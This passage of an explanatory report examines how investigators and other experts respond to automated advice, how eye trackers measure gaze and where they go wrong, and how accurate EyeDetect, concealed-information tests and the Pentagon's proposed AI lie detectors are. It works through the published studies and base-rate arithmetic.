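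*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports one exception to the pattern. Radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms first read by either an AI or a colleague. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the AI had made it, so they seem to have been more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

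### West Point cadets and the general public

Soldiers, like detectives, may have to act quickly on a machine's identification. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the 2022 Horowitz and Kahn survey described earlier. The members of the public came from nine countries, and all were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

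Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. They switched about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). The public switched more often, in about 12% of cases, and the description of the adviser had no significant effect. A table in the same paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

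These rates include every change of answer, for better or worse. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). In a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

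Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their algorithm aversion. The experiment had 236 cadets, who each played five easier rounds, and four of its nine conditions gave AI advice, so about 524 of the easier rounds should have included it. The analysis uses 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

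Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have made the cadets better judges of when to trust advice, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public and were better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against the public's 52%. With only two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups' responses to advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that adjustment can't account for every difference between people who enter a military academy and people who don't.

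Background knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so a general course on AI may do little for investigators. The Pakistani physicians had taken such a course and still did worse with flawed advice, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course had helped. Two studies in Jackson's review compared people's knowledge of AI with their performance. One found no benefit and the other found harm. Practice at the task itself seems a better form of training, because people must be able to recognise a wrong answer to reject it.

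The cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested. That is a sensible response to testing, but the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description carried no information about accuracy, and the cadets had no way of knowing this. A detective who trusts a product because its vendor says it has been extensively tested is in a similar position. Training should cover how to find out what the tests measured.

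### What carries over to investigators

None of these experiments involved a criminal investigation, and most took place under artificial conditions. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson's review took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI. The CORA and lung-pathology figures suggest that experts who are right give in roughly a third of the time when a machine contradicts them. That is a reasonable starting guess for a fingerprint or face examiner, but the results above show how much it could change with the examiner's experience and how the program displays its answer.

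Wrong advice was also much more common in these experiments than it should be with a good forensic instrument. The researchers planted errors in 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and in half of the ChatGPT recommendations for one group. Rarer errors give people fewer opportunities to follow an error but may make them more likely to follow each one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

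Investigators also get poor feedback. A pathologist's mistake may come to light when a treatment fails or a later test contradicts the diagnosis, but an investigator's omission errors tend to stay hidden. Even a guilty plea doesn't prove the match behind it was correct. People normally adjust their trust in a technology as they see how well it performs, but none of the studies in Jackson's review gave participants feedback on their performance. The experiments therefore can't show whether feedback would reduce the errors. They do resemble investigative work in this respect, though, because the physicians using CORA never learned which of its answers were wrong.

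For the same reason, a police force would find it hard to measure automation bias among its own staff. To count switches, it would need to know the true answer and what the examiner thought before seeing the machine's output. In a database search, the examiner usually has no earlier opinion to record, because the program chose the candidates.

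## What does an eye tracker measure?

To catch a wrong reading, an investigator has to know how the device produced it. An eye tracker measures the direction the eyes point and the width of the pupils. Any verdict in its report, such as "attentive" or "deceptive", is an inference from these measurements.

### From camera image to gaze point

Most eye trackers shine invisible infrared light at the eyes and film them. The light makes a small, bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. The tracker measures where this reflection lies relative to the pupil, as *An Examination of Recording Accuracy and Precision From Eye Tracking Data* explains. When the eye turns, the pupil moves much more in the camera image than the reflection does, so the gap between them shows how far the eye has turned. A slight head movement shifts both together, which helps the tracker distinguish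 head movements from eye movements.

Eyes differ in size and shape, so the same gap can mean different gaze directions in two people. To correct for this, the operator calibrates the tracker by asking each person to look at several targets in known positions, which the program uses to convert the gap into a point on the screen. The person then looks at targets again so the operator can measure how far off the tracker is, a step called validation. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* singles out eye tracking among the methods it covers because its error is so easy to measure.

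Calibration and validation both depend on people looking where they are told to. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, warn that newcomers often look away from a target too soon, and that an automatic procedure may not detect this. An unwilling suspect could presumably do the same on purpose.

In *Looking to Deceive*, Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026) used a typical arrangement to test 75 students for knowledge of a staged theft. Each student sat about 60 cm from a 24-inch monitor with their chin on a rest, while the tracker took 60 samples a second. The researchers calibrated the tracker on five points and repeated the calibration until the average error was below 0.5 degrees.

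On a screen 60 cm away, an error of half a degree is 60 × tan(0.5°), or about 0.5 cm, which is 19 pixels on that monitor. Suppose the employee in the office case has a list of file names on her screen, spaced 0.8 cm apart. If she looks at the middle of one name and the tracker is off by 0.5 cm towards the next, the recorded point will be only 0.3 cm from the middle of the wrong name. The report will then show her reading a file that she may never have looked at.

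An average can also hide a larger error in one part of the screen. If four calibration points are off by 0.2 degrees and the fifth by 1.5, the average is 0.46 degrees and the calibration passes, even though the tracker is off by about 1.6 cm near the fifth point.

### Drift, scatter and lost data

Niehorster and colleagues distinguish inaccuracy, which is an offset from the true gaze position, from imprecision, which is scatter in the readings while the eye stays still. Averaging many samples reduces scatter but does not remove an offset. A tight cluster of points on a photograph can therefore look convincing and still be in the wrong place.

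Ordinary laboratory trackers are accurate to about 0.5 degrees, but trackers that people wear like glasses can be much less accurate. In one study that Niehorster and colleagues describe, pairs of people worked together about 1.5 m apart while wearing trackers with errors of 1.7 to 3.4 degrees. A partner's eyes and mouth were less than 3 degrees apart, so the researchers could not tell whether a person was looking at the eyes or the mouth. They counted a look anywhere on the face as eye contact.

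The offset can also change during a session. If the head moves on the chin rest or the glasses slip down the nose, the recorded gaze drifts even though the eyes have not turned. *Validation of Gazepoint low-cost eye-tracking and psychophysiology bundle* reports an average error of 0.77 degrees for an inexpensive tracker, but the error on individual trials ranged from 0.23 to 13.53 degrees. At 60 cm, the largest error would put the gaze point more than 14 cm from its true position. An investigator should therefore ask for the error measured on the person being tracked, close to the moment in question, instead of the figure on the specification sheet.

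Trackers also lose data when people blink, look away or move out of the camera's range. People blink up to about 20 times a minute, and each blink lasts 150 to 400 milliseconds, so blinks alone can remove about a tenth of a recording. The Gazepoint tracker lost 8.3% of its data on average. The losses grew during the session and fell after the researchers recalibrated the tracker.

The reported data loss depends on how the software counts it. A 60 Hz tracker should deliver 600 samples in ten seconds. Suppose it delivers only 540 and marks 54 of these as invalid. Dividing the invalid samples by those delivered gives a loss of 10%, but only 486 of the expected 600 samples are usable, so 19% of the recording is missing. Each student in the theft experiment had usable data for a respectable 80% or more of the time on average, but a student close to that limit would have lost an average of nearly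 one second per five-second display.

### How settings create fixations and dwell times

The raw data are a list of positions. A filter sorts them into fixations and saccades, the rapid movements that carry the eye from one spot to the next. Some filters classify samples as a fixation when they stay close together for a minimum time, while others classify a movement as a saccade when it exceeds a certain speed. Someone has to choose the distance, time or speed, and a different choice can produce different fixations from the same recording.

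Under Cook and colleagues' rule, a fixation is at least six samples in a row within half a degree. At 60 samples a second, a look lasting 11 samples takes just under a fifth of a second and counts as a fixation. If the tracker loses the sixth sample and the filter doesn't bridge the gap, only five samples remain on each side, which is too few, so the look is missing from the report. With a minimum of four samples, the same look would appear as two fixations.

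Poor data can therefore look like a difference in behaviour. Niehorster and colleagues give the example of a study finding that fixations get shorter as children grow older. Recordings of infants usually have more scatter and more gaps than those of older children, and many filters handle such data badly, so the difference in data quality alone could produce the finding. The same problem could arise if an investigator compared a nervous suspect who kept moving with a calm one who sat still.

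Analysts relate gaze to objects in a picture by drawing a boundary around each object and measuring gaze inside it. Researchers call the enclosed regions areas of interest. Dwell time is the total time that gaze stays within such an area, so it depends on where the analyst drew the boundary. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026) imagine laboratories in Utrecht and Lund that test the same idea on the same photograph of a face but could get different results because they outline the eyes, nose and mouth differently. Adding a margin around an object increases the share of fixations that count as looks at it, and a rectangle includes more fixations than a close outline.

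Boundaries matter less when objects are few and far apart, because most fixations land on the objects themselves. The theft experiment showed one picture in each quarter of the screen, a layout that tolerates an error of half a centimetre. On a page of text or in a cluttered photograph of a room, the same error could easily assign a look to the neighbouring word or object. The software in the theft experiment also gave three different percentages for the time spent in one area, called dwell time, net dwell time and fixation time. A report that gives only one of these should state how the program calculated it and whether the analyst drew the boundaries before seeing the data.

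Pupil diameter responds to mental effort, but it responds far more to light. A change from a dark picture to a bright one can shrink the pupil by a millimetre or more, over ten times the effect of lying in the mock-crime experiment described earlier. Comparing pupil size between two pictures therefore means little unless they are equally bright and the room lighting stays constant. Light also disturbs the gaze point, because the centre of the pupil can shift as the pupil changes size, and many trackers record this shift as an eye movement. Even a real change in pupil size has more than one possible cause. Celniak and colleagues cite research in which pupils widened both when people concealed knowledge and when they revealed it.

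### Looking, noticing and knowing

Suppose the tracker works perfectly and shows that the employee looked at a photograph of the cash box for two seconds. A reader of the report might conclude that her eyes pointed at the box, that she noticed it, or that she recognised it because she had taken the money. The recording supports only the first conclusion. The second needs evidence of what she perceived, and the third needs evidence of what she knew or intended. Tests of hidden knowledge try to infer this from comparisons between pictures.

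People can look straight at something without noticing it when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into several slices of the last set. Only four radiologists noticed it, as *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* also recounts. Of the 20 who did not report it, 12 had looked directly at its location while it was visible.

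An inquiry that treated a look as proof of awareness would have been wrong about all 12 radiologists. They were searching for something small and white, and the gorilla was neither, so missing it was not careless. The experiment can't show how often radiologists miss a tumour of the same size, because nobody had asked them to look for gorillas and a gorilla has no medical meaning. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the problem in radiology, and some used unexpected objects that did matter, such as a large breast mass. In the gorilla experiment, the radiologists answered questions after the scan, so some could in principle have noticed the gorilla briefly and forgotten it.

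Expertise does not reliably protect against inattentional blindness. None of the novices in Drew's experiment noticed the gorilla, and skilled basketball players are more likely than beginners to notice the person in a gorilla suit in a well-known film of people passing a ball. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* found that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness.

Hooge and colleagues describe a similar gap in ordinary visual search, where people sometimes look at the target, carry on searching, and return to it later. A person can therefore look at a danger before recognizing it, which matters if an inquiry needs to know when they became aware of it.

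It is often safer to conclude that a person did not notice something than that they did. Hooge and colleagues say we can be confident that someone did not notice a small logo on a large advertisement if their gaze never came near it. But people can identify a large, isolated object from the corner of the eye, and nearby clutter makes this harder. The absence of a fixation is therefore weaker evidence that someone failed to notice a lorry on an empty road than that they failed to notice a small sign among many others. Lost data can also make it seem that a person never glanced at something.

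### Did the driver see the hazard?

People can miss hazards even when they are searching for them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues, who showed people photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and asked whether it was safe to drive. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it.

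The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes for which the agency had gaze records. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. A camera on the steering column monitored each driver's head and eyes.

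In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring system recorded the driver's gaze on the "front windshield" throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, showed her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The investigators put a driver of similar height in a parked car of the same model and asked him to hold a phone in that position. Each time he looked at the phone, the system recorded his gaze on the windshield.

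The camera did not capture the space between the steering wheel and the windshield, so the system could not distinguish a look at the phone from a look at the road behind it. Ordinary tracking error doesn't explain the result, because the system's error could reach 4.1 degrees, or 2.6 inches at the distance of the windshield's lower edge, and the investigators placed their test markers at least that far from the edge. When the driver had no phone and looked at markers below the edge, the system correctly classified those looks as off the road.

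A better camera would not have settled whether the Philadelphia driver saw the stopped cars, either. Another car had swerved around them just ahead of her and may have blocked her view. Her vehicle's record of traffic ahead covered only two seconds, so the NTSB could not tell when her view cleared. The NTSB also estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the state's legal standard for impairment. Her phone records showed no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators did not have access to the phone, so they described phone use only as likely.

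The San Antonio record shows how a decision threshold can lead a system to classify a driver who frequently looks away as "attentive". In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system treated a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road of as little as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The stored record contained five readings a second, so the final glance was a single reading.

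The driver had told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all", and he later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. An investigator could have taken the system's output as confirmation, but the NTSB looked at a longer period and found that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds and had received two alerts. He had not braked or steered, although the driver ahead had managed to change lanes. The NTSB concluded that he was distracted by the screen and relied too much on the automation.

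In the Philadelphia case, the board also suggested that the driver had probably used her phone in a way that avoided alerts. This is a claim about what she knew or intended, and the evidence for it is weaker. She had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash, so she may have learned to keep her eyes up, but people also rest a phone on the steering wheel because it is comfortable. The investigators never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew the system.

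## Can eye tracking show that a suspect is lying or hiding knowledge?

The camera in the Philadelphia car recorded where the driver's eyes pointed, but investigators had to guess what she knew. Two kinds of test are designed to replace that guess with a measurement by comparing a person's reactions to different statements or pictures. The ocular-motor deception test, sold as EyeDetect, is meant to detect lies, and the concealed information test, hidden knowledge of a crime. Both have separated guilty volunteers from innocent ones in some experiments but largely failed to in others.

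### How EyeDetect scores a lie

EyeDetect's format comes from a polygraph technique that its developers designed to screen travellers at ports of entry. The statements cover two offences, and each serves as the comparison for the other. In the office case, one could be the theft of the cash and the other the sale of customer records. Someone who took only the cash has to lie about the theft but can tell the truth about the records, so the developers expect that person to react differently to the two sets of statements. They expect little difference from someone who did neither.

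The instructions warn examinees that they will fail unless they answer quickly and accurately. Half the statements are admissions ("I took the $20 from the secretary's purse") and half are denials, so an innocent person has to answer "false" to the admissions and "true" to the denials. Over the five rounds, each person gives 80 answers on each topic.

For each measurement, such as pupil size at the moment of answering, the program compares the reaction to the first offence with the average reaction to the second, and also with the average for the second offence and the neutral statements together. Each comparison is a subtraction. If lying raises the pupil's reaction by one unit, someone who took only the cash scores 1 on both comparisons. Someone who also sold the records scores 1 − 1 = 0 on the first and 1 − ½ = ½ on the second. A person guilty of both offences may therefore look more truthful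 than someone guilty of one.

Pupil size and response time are the most useful measurements. In two mock-crime experiments that Kircher and Raskin summarise, the best pupil measure had an average correlation with guilt of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Response time had an average correlation of −0.51. The negative sign means that guilty people answered the incriminating statements relatively quickly. Errors and blinks were the weakest indicators. Results were only moderately consistent across the five rounds, with a reliability of 0.55 for the best pupil measure, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

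### The developers' results

With the standard test, the developers' formulas cleared 89% of the innocent people whose data were used to build them, compared with the 84% of new innocent people mentioned earlier. The share wrongly flagged therefore rose from 11% to 16%, while detection of the guilty hardly changed. In the most convincing check, the developers applied a formula from an earlier American experiment to students in Mexico, where it flagged 82% of the guilty and cleared 88% of the innocent. A formula that fitted only the quirks of the first group would have done much worse.

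The test did badly with employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA), whom the developers questioned about minor security violations. In a first study, they derived a formula that correctly classified 73% of the guilty and 88% of the innocent. When they tried it on 60 other employees, it flagged only 17 of 34 guilty people and wrongly flagged 5 of 26 innocent ones.

Kircher and Raskin give several reasons for discounting this result. The researchers could not offer the employees a reward for passing, many participants were polygraph examiners who knew failing had no real consequences, and the studies had to rely on people's own accounts of what they had done. These are fair points, and Cook and colleagues had found that the test worked better when people had more to gain by passing. But the NSA studies were the closest of these experiments to workplace screening, because the employees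 answered questions about things they had really done.

Kircher and Raskin also report a field study of 154 applicants for government jobs in Mexico. The formula correctly classified about 85% of the liars and 88% of the truthful applicants. The 71 liars had taken a test about illegal drug use and other offences, and later admitted in a polygraph examination that they had used drugs. The 83 applicants counted as truthful had taken a different test, about espionage and sabotage, and the researchers assumed they were innocent because spies are rare.

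The liars and the truthful applicants therefore answered different questions, so some of the difference in their eye measurements could have come from the subject matter. The study cannot show how often the drug test would accuse an honest applicant, because nobody in it was known to be telling the truth about drugs. It also leaves out liars who never confessed, who may have been harder to detect. Kircher and Raskin acknowledge that they used all 154 people to choose the measurements before testing the formula, so the accuracy figures may be too high.

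Almost all of this research came from the developers' own laboratory, which matters because they have a financial interest. Kircher and Raskin themselves hoped that other teams would take up the work.

### The case against the test

The legal scholar Leonetti argues in *Abracadabra, Hocus Pocus, Same Song, Different Chorus* that EyeDetect repeats the polygraph's basic mistake of inferring a lie from a bodily response. She writes that this inference is valid only if lying alone causes the response, but stress, embarrassment or careful thought could also cause it. A truthful suspect who knows that a badly worded answer could lead to prison will probably think hard before answering.

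Her standard of proof is too strict for an investigative lead. A fever can have many causes, but it is still useful evidence of infection if doctors know how often it occurs in people without an infection. EyeDetect's developers have measured how often truthful people react as if they were lying, but mainly in volunteers who had little to fear. If the employee is innocent of the theft but terrified of losing her job over it, and nobody seriously suspects her of selling records, that fear alone could make her react differently to the two topics. The mock-crime experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens.

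Leonetti also objects that the developers cannot independently verify who is lying in a real case, so any cut-off between truth and deception is a judgement call. They do know who is lying in a mock crime, because they assigned the roles, but the problem arises when they apply the cut-off to real cases, as the Mexican study shows. Some real answers are also inaccurate without being lies. A man who claims self-defence may sincerely remember a threat as greater than it was, and a test that can only label answers truthful or deceptive has no category for his.

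Leonetti's objection to group averages is weaker. She warns that people with unusually large pupils could fail because the developers based the test on average responses. But the program scales each person's pupil readings to that person's own range before comparing reactions to different statements, so naturally large pupils should not matter. She also writes that group results have no predictive value for an individual, but the developers did classify individuals and count the errors. Unusual patterns of reaction are still a problem, and Leonetti notes that mental illness and developmental disabilities are more common among people in the criminal justice system than among student volunteers.

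Automation removes one source of error, because a computer has no tone of voice or facial expression that could reveal which answer is expected. Leonetti replies that outsiders are less likely to discover a programmer's mistake than a mistake by an examiner in the room, especially if the software is proprietary.

### Testing for knowledge instead of lies

A concealed information test avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a theory of lying. If a thief took a gold ring, the examiner might show a suspect earrings, a necklace, the ring, a brooch and a bracelet. Only someone who knows what the thief took should find the ring special. Psychologists call the automatic reaction to something meaningful an orienting response. The effort of hiding recognition may cause further changes in the body. Police in Japan carry out about 5,000 polygraph examinations of this kind a year.

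The design also lets us estimate how often the test will accuse an innocent person. In Celniak and colleagues' polygraph test, the examiner scored five pictures for each of four crime details. If an innocent person's reactions are random, each true detail has a one-in-five chance of provoking the strongest reaction, which earns two points, and a one-in-five chance of provoking the second strongest, which earns one. The probability of reaching the five points that count as guilty is then 63/625, or about 10%. In the experiment, the polygraph wrongly flagged 2 of 17 innocent people, or 12%.

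This estimate holds only if innocent people don't know the details and the true detail doesn't stand out for some other reason. In the office case, the investigator could show pictures of five cash boxes, but the test would be useless if the employee had seen the real one on a colleague's desk every day. Celniak and colleagues say that examiners who rely on this test alone need at least four suitable details, and an investigator may not find that many in a theft from a shared office.

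### A score of 37 out of 39

Celniak and colleagues adapted the test for an eye tracker by showing four pictures at once, one of them a true detail of the mock theft. They covered seven details and showed each set of pictures three times, for 7.5 seconds each time. A program compared how long and how often each person looked at the true detail with how long and how often they looked at the other three, and also used pupil size. The best classifier flagged 18 of the 20 guilty volunteers and cleared all 19 innocent ones, so it was right about 37 of 39 people (94.9%). The polygraph was right about 30 of 34.

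The comparison favoured the eye tracker in several ways. The eye-tracking test used seven details, while the polygraph test used four. The polygraph test showed pictures one at a time, so any difference in accuracy could have come from the layout instead of the measurement. The researchers also scored the polygraph with a fixed points rule that used only the skin's electrical conductance, but tuned the eye-tracking classifier on the same volunteers they were testing. They report no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

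The five excluded polygraph recordings also complicate the comparison. The paper gives different reasons for the exclusions in different places: an expert could not reach a conclusion, the data were poor, or there were signs that people were trying to interfere with the test. Two of the five people were innocent, so police would have been wrong about both if they had treated such signs as evidence of guilt.

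The two weaker classifiers, which were right 64% and 74% of the time, flagged at least 90% of the guilty but cleared only about 40% and 50% of the innocent. If an agency had used one of these programs instead, about 50% to 60% of the innocent volunteers would have failed based on the same eye movements.

The reported score is probably too high because of how the researchers chose the classifier. They tried 36 combinations of two settings and also varied the number of measurements the classifier used. They trained each version on all but two volunteers, tested it on those two, and repeated this with other pairs. This is a sensible way to use a small sample, but they then chose the version that scored best on the same 39 people and reported that score. The paper does not describe a separate group kept back for a final test.

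Picking the best score from several versions of a classifier can make an ordinary test look impressive. If every version is really 85% accurate, a single version has about a 5% chance of getting at least 37 of 39 people right, while the best of ten independent versions has a 43% chance. The versions in the experiment were not independent, because they all used the same recordings, so we can't use this calculation to work out how much selection inflated the best score.

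Even without this problem, 39 people are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 37 out of 39 runs from about 83% to 99%, and the polygraph's runs from about 73% to 97%. Clearing all 19 innocent volunteers is still compatible with a test that wrongly flags up to 18% of innocent people.

### When guilty people try to hide it

Three months later, Milosavljević and colleagues published a similar experiment with a very different result. They divided 75 psychology students into three equal groups. The guilty group stole an envelope of cheques from a professor's office, and the researchers asked them to avoid detection without telling them how. One innocent group read a general news report of the theft. The other innocent group read an article that described and pictured the crime details, and the researchers told them to respond naturally.

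The guilty students were almost indistinguishable from the innocent ones who knew nothing. Four classifiers classified between 48% and 66% of these students correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best flagged 14 of the 25 guilty students and cleared 19 of the 25 innocent. Another cleared every innocent student but flagged only one of the guilty. Only 22 of 1,000 random shufflings of the labels did as well as the best classifier, so its 66% may not be pure luck. But the result was no longer significant after correction for three comparisons.

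The innocent students who had read the details spent an average of 35% of the viewing time on the picture that the researchers were measuring, compared with 23% for the uninformed students and 24% for the guilty. The best classifiers distinguished the informed innocent students from the uninformed ones with 92% accuracy. An investigator who took this gaze pattern as a sign of guilt would mostly have accused innocent people who had read the newspaper.

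A real suspect who was innocent but had read about the crime might behave differently, because someone who fears an accusation also has a reason to hide what they know. The experiment did not include such people. The researchers also did not ask the guilty students whether they had controlled their eyes or paid less attention, so the experiment cannot show which they did.

| | Celniak and colleagues | Milosavljević and colleagues |
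|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 39, aged 19 to 60 | 75 students, aged 20 to 22 |
| Displays containing a true detail | 21, for 7.5 seconds each | 16, for 5 seconds each |
| Pupil size included | Yes | No |
| Guilty and uninformed innocent people classified correctly | 64–95%, depending on the classifier | 48–66%, depending on the classifier |

Milosavljević and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. Their students were used to psychology experiments and could look wherever they liked, whereas Celniak's volunteers had to familiarise themselves with all four pictures, which could well have made it harder to hide recognition. They also point out that Celniak's team repeated its displays. Repetition probably explains little, though, because their own students also saw each crime detail four times, in different displays.

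Celniak's data weaken the case for pupil size as an explanation. The typical pupil measurements of the guilty and innocent groups were almost the same, and the guilty group's were slightly smaller, although recognition would be expected to widen the pupil. People find it hard to control their pupils, but Milosavljević and colleagues left pupil size out because they could not keep the lighting constant.

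Model selection may also account for some of the gap. Milosavljević and colleagues tested their model on people whose data they had not used at any step of building it, including choosing the measurements. Celniak and colleagues have published their raw eye-tracking data, so another team could repeat the analysis with the same separation and see how much of the 95% remains. Testing the original classifier, unchanged, on new people who have a strong reason to beat it would be more informative.

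### Facing a live observer

Suspects usually face a person as well as a screen. Foucher and Huckauf (2026), in *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times*, tested whether the signs of concealment still appear in that setting. Their 37 participants each chose a numbered card and then sat opposite a "mentalist", who was really one of the experimenters' helpers. As the six possible cards appeared one at a time, participants tried to reveal their choice with their eyes, hide it, or make the mentalist believe they had chosen another card. They wore eye-tracking glasses.

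When participants were hiding which card they had chosen, their pupils widened to 5.3% above their starting size 0.84 seconds after that card appeared, compared with 1.4% for the other cards. But pupils also widened more for the chosen card than for the others when participants were trying to reveal their choice, so the reaction indicates that the card mattered to them but doesn't show that they were being deceptive.

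The pupil evidence is also weaker than it appears from these figures. Average pupil size over the first two and a half seconds did not differ between the chosen card and the others. The researchers found differences only at moments when the response to the chosen card peaked. They picked those moments from the same data, and any random bump in the curve would have looked larger at its peak.

People hiding a card also made fewer and longer fixations than people revealing one, at 0.92 fixations a second against 1.11. This pattern depends on the test's layout. In an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, people hiding a card made more and shorter fixations when the cards appeared in pairs. A formula trained on one layout could therefore classify a guilty person as innocent on another. In the earlier study,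 the presence of a passive observer made no significant difference to the eye movements.

When the mentalist asked a yes-or-no question about the card, fixations and blinks no longer distinguished lies from the truth. Response times still did, since people took about two seconds to lie and 1.1 seconds to answer truthfully. EyeDetect's formula relies on guilty people responding relatively quickly to incriminating statements, so whether a fast or slow response suggests lying can depend on the task.

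Foucher and Huckauf report average differences but do not say how many individuals a test could have classified correctly. Nothing bad happened to participants whose card the mentalist guessed. The study supports further research on wearable trackers but provides no accuracy figure that police could use in an interview.

### What a positive result means

Suppose an agency gives EyeDetect to 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are guilty of whatever the test asks about. At the accuracy rates the developers report for new people, the test flags 82.1% of the ten guilty applicants, or about eight. It also flags 15.9% of the 990 innocent ones, or about 157. The positive predictive value is 8.2 ÷ (8.2 + 157.4), or about 5%, which means that about 19 out of 20 applicants who fail the test are innocent.

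The table shows the same calculation for two other sets of results from Kircher and Raskin. It also shows what the calculation gives if half of the people tested are guilty, as in a typical experiment.

| Source of the accuracy figures | Guilty flagged, out of 10 | Innocent flagged, out of 990 | Positive predictive value, 1% guilty | Positive predictive value, 50% guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, people used to build the formula | 8 | 109 | 7% | 88% |
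| Standard test, new people | 8 | 157 | 5% | 84% |
| NSA employees, new people | 5 | 190 | 3% | 72% |

An agency therefore cannot tell from the laboratory figures alone how far to trust a positive result. The developers consider the test best suited to screening, but guilty people are often rarest among those screened. A positive result would be more reliable if the behaviour were common. If 20% of applicants had recently used illegal drugs, and the test were as accurate as it was on new people in the laboratory, 56% of those who failed would be guilty.

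In the office case, one of the forty employees is the thief. If all forty took the test, it would probably flag the thief and about six innocent colleagues, so a positive result alone would mean a 12% chance of guilt. A score of 94% is stronger evidence than a positive result alone, and investigators can adjust this probability for the base rate. In a group where half the people are guilty, 94% corresponds to odds of about 15.7 to 1 in favour of guilt. In the office, the odds before the test were 39 to 1 against. Dividing 15.7 by 39 gives odds of about 0.4 to 1, or a probability of about 29%.

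That calculation assumes the formula's probabilities are accurate for this employee and no earlier evidence pointed toward or away from her. If so, the investigator has good reason to look at her more closely, but she is still more likely innocent than guilty. Door records showing she had already left could easily outweigh the score.

A defender of screening could reply that nobody should treat a fail as proof. The test would narrow 1,000 applicants to about 166 and raise the proportion of guilty people among them from 1% to 5%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the applicants who fail. If they get a careful background check, the harm to the 157 innocent people among them is mostly lost time and intrusion. If they are rejected, those 157 people lose a job. A second test would help only if it didn't make the same mistakes, and an applicant whose nervousness affects EyeDetect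 may well fail a polygraph for the same reason.

The two guilty applicants who pass are a separate risk. Only about one in 470 people who pass is guilty, mostly because few applicants are guilty to begin with. If the agency skips its usual checks on people who pass, it could miss a guilty applicant whom those checks would have caught.

### The Pentagon's Polygraph Next

The US Department of Defense has requested $30.3 million over five years, including $6.42 million in 2027, to develop new lie detectors for vetting staff and finding "insider threats" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). The programme, called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, would combine contactless sensors with automated scoring and decision aids. Congress had not approved the money when the article appeared on 25 September.

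The department chose two companies to build prototypes in 2023. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and the other's device tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. These signals differ from those EyeDetect uses, but they too can have causes other than lying.

Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools in July to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. By then, officials said that some of this AI was not part of the current overhaul of polygraph interviews. This does not mean the programme has been cancelled, but it is unclear how much of the original plan remains.

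Critics told Sternstein that such tools lack scientific backing, would compound errors and might violate civil liberties. Training is one way errors could compound. A scoring program has to learn from examples of people known to have lied or told the truth, and these are hard to find outside the laboratory. If developers used past polygraph verdicts instead, the program would learn to reproduce the examiners' mistakes, and its agreement with the examiners would look like accuracy.

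The department has increasingly used polygraphs to look for people who leak to the press, and Stanciuc cites a report that about 50 officers on the Joint Staff had taken one. Suppose one of those 50 was a leaker and a new device matched EyeDetect's laboratory accuracy on new people. It would have an 82% chance of flagging the leaker and would also flag about eight innocent officers.

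## Do ranked matches sway fingerprint and face examiners?

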